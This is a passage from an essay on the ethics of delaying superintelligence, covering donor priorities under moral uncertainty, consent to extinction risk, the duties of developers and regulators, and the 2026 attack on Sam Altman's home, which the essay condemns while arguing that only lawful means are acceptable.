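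Someone who takes the outside view might reasonably cut a p(doom) of 10% to 5% or 1%. At 1%, delay would be a loss rather than a gain for people now alive, so this scepticism can change how delay ranks as an altruistic priority. It can't justify treating the risk as zero, and it applies equally to confident predictions that companies will solve alignment in time.

### Acting without a single ranking

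A donor may be unsure about morality as well as about AI. Suppose she gives 40% probability to the view that only people now alive matter, 35% to the impersonal view and 25% to a view that puts farmed animals first. If she multiplies what is at stake on each view by its probability, the impersonal view outweighs the others even if she lowers its probability to 1%, because 10²⁴ lives are at stake on that view. The problem of fanaticism therefore arises for moral theories as well as for gambles.

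A donor can avoid this by dividing her money in proportion to her confidence in each moral view. Out of $10,000, she might give $4,000 to a malaria charity, $3,500 to AI work and $2,500 to animal welfare. Delay comes first only if the views that favor it most together hold the largest share. If p(doom) is 10% and a bill to delay AI is close to passing, delay could also be the best option on the view that only people now alive matter, which would raise its share to 75%. But proportional division makes more sense for the world's spending than for one person's. If donors as a whole give AI work far less than she thinks it deserves, she corrects the balance fastest by giving it all her money.

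Another approach is to look for acts that are good on most views. For example, better security at AI companies appeals both to people who want a pause and to people who only want to stay ahead of China. DiGiovanni warns that such acts are less safe than they look, because an act with a clearly good aim can fail to achieve it or do damage elsewhere. Delay could be the top priority under this approach if it took the form of a conditional pause. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% could accept this more easily than an immediate pause, because it would have few downsides unless a safety test found a problem.

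People can also spend money now to keep the option of pausing later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a year's pause would save 300 million lives on balance, and a 90% chance that it would lose 50 million. Pausing now loses 15 million lives in expectation. If people instead train inspectors and learn to monitor chips, then pause only if the evidence supports it, they gain up to 30 million. This is roughly what the company employees asked for in July. If the chance that a pause would help is 40%, pausing now gains 90 million lives. Waiting for evidence gains 120 million if the evidence is sure to arrive in time, but only 60 million if there is an even chance that it will. Pausing now is then better unless the evidence is more than 75% likely to arrive in time.

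In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, Vinding thinks altruists generally act too soon, because a single new consideration can turn a good act into a bad one. He suggests spending a year each on values, causes and ways to help, which would take less than a tenth of a 40-year career. West (2026) argues in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* that people often already have the relevant facts but haven't put them together, which is a reason to expect more thinking to help.

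But according to Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, superintelligence could arrive before Vinding's student finishes reading. Saving money until the situation is clearer, which DiGiovanni says may be justified, has the same drawback. If waiting a year means a 30% chance that a gift will come too late, what the donor learns in that year must make the gift at least 43% more effective to justify the wait. Someone who has never compared organisations could easily gain that much from a few weeks of research, but someone who has already compared them would need to expect a major discovery.

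## Consent, responsibility and limits on what may be done

The calculations so far treat a catastrophe as a harm that a donor or government can weigh against delayed cures or unfunded malaria nets. Some opponents of superintelligence think this leaves out the main objection, which is that a few companies are gambling with everyone else's lives without their consent. On this view, building superintelligence is wrong and someone should stop it, even if the gamble would do more good than harm on average.

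### The taxi and the surgeon

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has started to open. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström thinks Sam Altman faces a similar choice when OpenAI is about to release a more capable model. The benefits are much larger than five minutes, but 8 billion lives are at stake, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and the people at risk, unlike the taxi passengers, have not been asked for their consent.

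The taxi analogy makes the benefits look too small. If superintelligence might let people live for 1,400 years, Bostrom's comparison with a heart patient considering dangerous surgery seems fairer. But the objection about permission applies to surgery too, because a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if the odds were good and the operation went well.

Häggström also describes the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some of the physicists had worried it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, though their report still called for more work. Physicists now know it couldn't have happened, but the people in charge did not know that at the time, and they took the risk on behalf of everyone alive.

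Few people would object to a risk of one in a trillion, so the argument needs a limit on acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for continued AI development, partly because AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a limit of his own but thinks the current risk is far above it. He warns against applying a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

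Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people endanger others every day, by driving to work or passing on the flu. This is a good objection to the claim that imposing risk without consent is always wrong. Americans have roughly a 1% chance of dying on the roads over a lifetime, and drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission. But most people who face that risk also benefit from cars, and legislators can lower speed limits when too many people die, whereas nobody could revise the rules after an extinction.

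### Whose consent, and to what

Informed consent in medicine means that a patient can refuse treatment. Applying that rule to AI would give each of 8 billion people a veto, and someone would always use it. The same veto would have stopped most large engineering projects. Yet the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that nothing less than a right to opt out should be called informed consent.

Häggström therefore asks for something weaker, "democratically legitimate collective consent". He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2026 he set a more specific minimum, that a "solid majority of the world's population" should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

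No existing institution can obtain the required consent. American voters could elect a government that let OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead, but Americans make up only about 4% of humanity. People in China cannot vote their government out, and about 30% of the people at risk are children. For now, requiring consent amounts to a ban, although Häggström rejected the individual veto because a blanket prohibition seemed too strict. A treaty ratified by countries with most of the world's people would probably come closest to meeting the requirement.

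Voters would also need to know what they were agreeing to. Someone who would accept a 1% risk might refuse a 10% one, and experts cannot tell her which risk she faces.

Suppose, though, that a world referendum approved a 5% risk of extinction by 60% to 40%. That might satisfy Häggström, but 3.2 billion people would face a danger they had voted against. Democracies sometimes impose deadly risks on people who voted against them, as when they go to war, but many also protect some rights from being overridden by a vote. The vote also wouldn't reduce the risk. Someone who thought 5% far too high could keep campaigning for delay, as losing parties do after elections, but could no longer object that the public hadn't been consulted.

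Requiring consent could also block a project that expected value favours. For example, under the earlier break-even rule for people now alive, a year's delay causes more deaths than it can prevent if the risk of extinction is 0.5%. If most people still refused consent to the project, someone who put consent first would have to support the delay.

A defender of an early launch might say that people would agree if they understood how much longer they could live. Häggström considers this a kind of paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he doesn't favour a kind that offers people radically longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. Doctors presume consent when a patient is unconscious and cannot answer, but most people could answer if asked about an early launch.

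### People who would die waiting

A law against superintelligence would stop companies from trying to save people who are sick. If developers need permission to endanger people, campaigners may therefore seem to need permission from the sick before they delay a cure.

Suppose a hospital could make a drug that would cure a dying patient, but making it carried a 5% chance of releasing a virus that would kill the whole town. She would have a strong claim to the drug if it endangered only her, but it endangers everyone, so the town may refuse without her permission. She can still insist that people listen to her, look for a safer way to make the drug, and stop delaying once they find one.

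So the sick have a claim to take part in the decision but not a veto over delay. If both sides had a veto, people could neither build superintelligence nor forbid it. Some default has to apply when people disagree, and not endangering others is a reasonable one, though it is not entirely neutral because it favours people who can wait. In the hospital example, the patient and the townspeople are different people, whereas almost everyone could both gain and lose from superintelligence. This is a reason to decide collectively rather than by comparing the rights of two groups.

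### Developers, regulators and bystanders

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Nearly all their opponents disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Anyone who sides with the opponents will think the case for stopping AI development depends on who decides.

Suppose an engineer's work at an AI company raises the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, which is equivalent to 80 expected deaths. She also gives $400,000 to a malaria charity, which saves 80 lives at $5,000 each. Her donation saves as many lives as her work is expected to take. But if harming people is worse than failing to help them, she can't justify endangering some people by rescuing others, just as a factory owner can't justify poisoning a river by funding a hospital. On that view, she has to stop endangering people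 before she asks which cause is best to support.

An employee of an AI company might defend staying by saying that someone else would take her job if she left. Häggström lists this as one of four likely explanations for why the companies carry on, along with a belief that one's own company should build superintelligent AI first, confidence that it can handle the danger, and commercial pressure. He adds that these explanations are not necessarily excuses. By his account, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI, so each attempt to put AI in safer hands added a competitor.

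A careful company might lower the total risk by entering the race. If its entry cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, it would save 80 million lives in expectation, though it might itself cause the extinction. A strict rule against endangering people would forbid it from entering. Such a rule seems too strict, because everyone would be safer and would have good reason to consent. The weakest part of this argument is the 9% estimate, because a founder's opinion of her own carefulness is poor evidence for it.

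A rule against doing harm also needs a definition of which harms count. Ordinary acts can have terrible, unforeseeable effects in the distant future, so a rule that covered every harm might forbid almost everything. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that this problem remains even if unforeseen benefits are just as likely, because doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). The natural solution is to limit the rule to harms that people can foresee. This would not excuse the heads of AI companies. In 2023 Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10–25%, and Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

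Regulators have stronger duties than bystanders because protecting people is their job, and because governments forbid citizens from using force to do that job themselves. A building inspector who finds a block of flats about to collapse can't leave it open on the grounds that she could save more lives by volunteering at a clinic. Similarly, an official responsible for AI can't excuse neglecting that duty on the grounds that fighting malaria would save more lives.

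The nurse with $5,000 to give is neither a developer nor a regulator, but she might still think that she should stop a wrong before relieving a misfortune. If one child falls into a pond and an attacker pushes another in, a passer-by who can save only one has no obvious reason to choose the second, since either child would lose just as much by drowning. The passer-by may have some further reason to stand up to the attacker, but that kind of reason would need to be extremely strong to change many of the nurse's choices.

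If the bill to delay AI must clear three hurdles, each with a one-in-100 chance, and the delay would cut extinction risk by one percentage point, a donor's gift to the campaign saves about 0.007 lives. To prefer the campaign to a malaria charity that would save one life with the same gift, she would have to consider preventing a wrongful death about 145 times as important as preventing a death from malaria. Some malaria deaths may also involve wrongs, for instance if rich countries broke promises when they cut aid. For a bystander, calling AI development a wrong therefore matters less than the chance of stopping it.

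### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Critics worry that people who put one cause above all others will think anything done for it is permissible. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a gate. In an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw it, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was injured in either attack.

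According to the affidavit, he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. It allegedly said that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example". eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes earlier online messages in which he called AI development "a race to the grave" and wrote that it was "time to actually act".

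The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). In June the police were looking for a woman who might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). Someone also fired a gun at Altman's home within days of the first attack, but Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (2026) says that the authorities attributed only the first to hatred of AI.

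The main groups that campaign against superintelligence condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over about two years, but he had no role in the group and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. Altman himself wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026).

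People disagree about whether warnings of extinction are partly to blame for violence. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who thinks apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing violent extremists with people who want regulation or a pause. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that describing AI as inevitable can also make people desperate.

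One attack by a man who may have been psychotic can't settle this. PauseAI's claim that movements restrain people is plausible, but its own forum evidently did not restrain everyone. The case of a co-founder of Stop AI, a more confrontational group, is more troubling for campaigners. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him that year and remains committed to nonviolence.

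Campaigners should therefore watch for members who are losing patience, and avoid suggesting that any one person is the obstacle to humanity's survival. They should still discuss the danger, because if AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone, people need to hear about it to do anything lawful to prevent it.

### Lawful force and unlawful violence

Yudkowsky responded to the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He acknowledges that a ban on superintelligence would rest on force, as all laws do. But he argues that force under a good law, unlike an attack in the night, is predictable and avoidable, because people know what will provoke it and can choose not to do that. He wants Altman to face no threat except the one everyone else would face under the law.

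His main argument is that violence wouldn't work. A ban has to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in California. If one researcher or executive disappeared, others would continue, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips. He compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which won't help however sure the parents are that the child will die. People who feared nuclear war after 1945 negotiated limits on the spread of nuclear weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines.

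Violence also reduces public sympathy for a movement. Yudkowsky thinks some supporters of faster AI taunt their opponents to provoke attacks, because they know attacks would help their own side.

Commenters on the essay objected that violence sometimes succeeds, citing the English Civil War and the American Revolution. Others replied that those rebels could not change the government through elections. One commenter who had reviewed studies of protest was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another doubted such studies because academics would be reluctant to publish evidence that violent protests do work. The general evidence is therefore weaker than Yudkowsky suggests, but his point about AI is stronger because it requires only that researchers and companies be replaceable.

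The use of force in his treaty also raises a problem of consent. He would allow an air strike on an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed, even in North Korea, which he doubts would retaliate with nuclear weapons. If a strike had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed 100 million people, the expected death toll would be one million, and many of those people would live in countries that never signed the treaty. The strike might still be justified, but anyone who objects to AI companies risking other people's lives should want broad international agreement for this risk too.

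### Whether expected value can set the limits

In the first example of a one-year pause, a second of delay did about as much good as saving two lives. Killing someone to gain a second would still have negative expected value on any sensible estimate, once the damage to the cause is counted. If the murder had even a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a year-long pause, the expected loss would be about three seconds, and the real chance is surely far higher. The gain would probably be close to zero, since other people would carry on the victim's work.

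Firebombing Sam Altman's home is wrong mainly because he, his husband and their toddler have a right not to be burned, however likely anyone thinks an AI catastrophe is. Damage to the campaign for delay is a lesser reason. Self-defence doesn't justify such an attack, even if people who endanger others lose some of their protection, as attackers do. It normally permits force only when a threat is imminent, the force would stop it and nothing milder would. Violence against AI executives would not stop the threat, and people can still turn to courts and legislatures. The view that developers wrong people by endangering them without their consent also condemns arson, because an arsonist endangers people without their consent too.

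A second argument is that people who conclude that a terrible act would save the world are usually mistaken, and someone experiencing psychosis may be unable to tell that they are. A rule that let each person act on her own estimates would apply to everyone. Someone convinced that delay kills 170,000 people a day could use it to justify attacking campaigners for a pause. No one would be safe under such a rule, including those who want to use it.

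A consequentialist can accept this argument and adopt a firm rule against violence, because people who make exceptions will mostly make them wrongly. Railton's Juan similarly does more good by not calculating before he visits his wife. The rule is then based on expected value, but it is separate from a ranking of causes, and it would give way in a hypothetical case where the calculation favouring violence was certainly right. Someone who thinks rights matter in themselves doesn't have to rely on that case never arising. Either way, a ranking can't supply the limits by itself, though it can help people choose the most useful of the actions open to them within those limits.

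In any cause, a wrongful act can look good if one counts only its benefits. Stealing $5,000 from a millionaire to buy malaria nets looks good if one counts only the lives saved. Larger stakes make such acts more tempting, though most campaigners are tempted by milder ones than violence, such as exaggerating evidence or misleading a legislator.

### Hunger strikes and blockades

PauseAI US works only within the law. Its director, Holly Elmore, told Goldman that she expelled the two founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

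A hunger strike physically endangers only the striker. It can show the striker's sincerity, but sincerity is no evidence about the risk from AI, and a striker who threatens to die unless a company gives in is no longer only trying to persuade. A blockade needs more justification because it burdens people who haven't agreed to it. The usual defence of civil disobedience is that protesters break the law openly, hurt nobody and accept the punishment, to make the majority reconsider. This defence fits the complaint about consent quite well when protesters demand a vote or a law, but poorly when they try to impose their own decision. Blocking an office for an afternoon delays superintelligence by next to nothing, so protesters who could get the same attention lawfully should do that instead.
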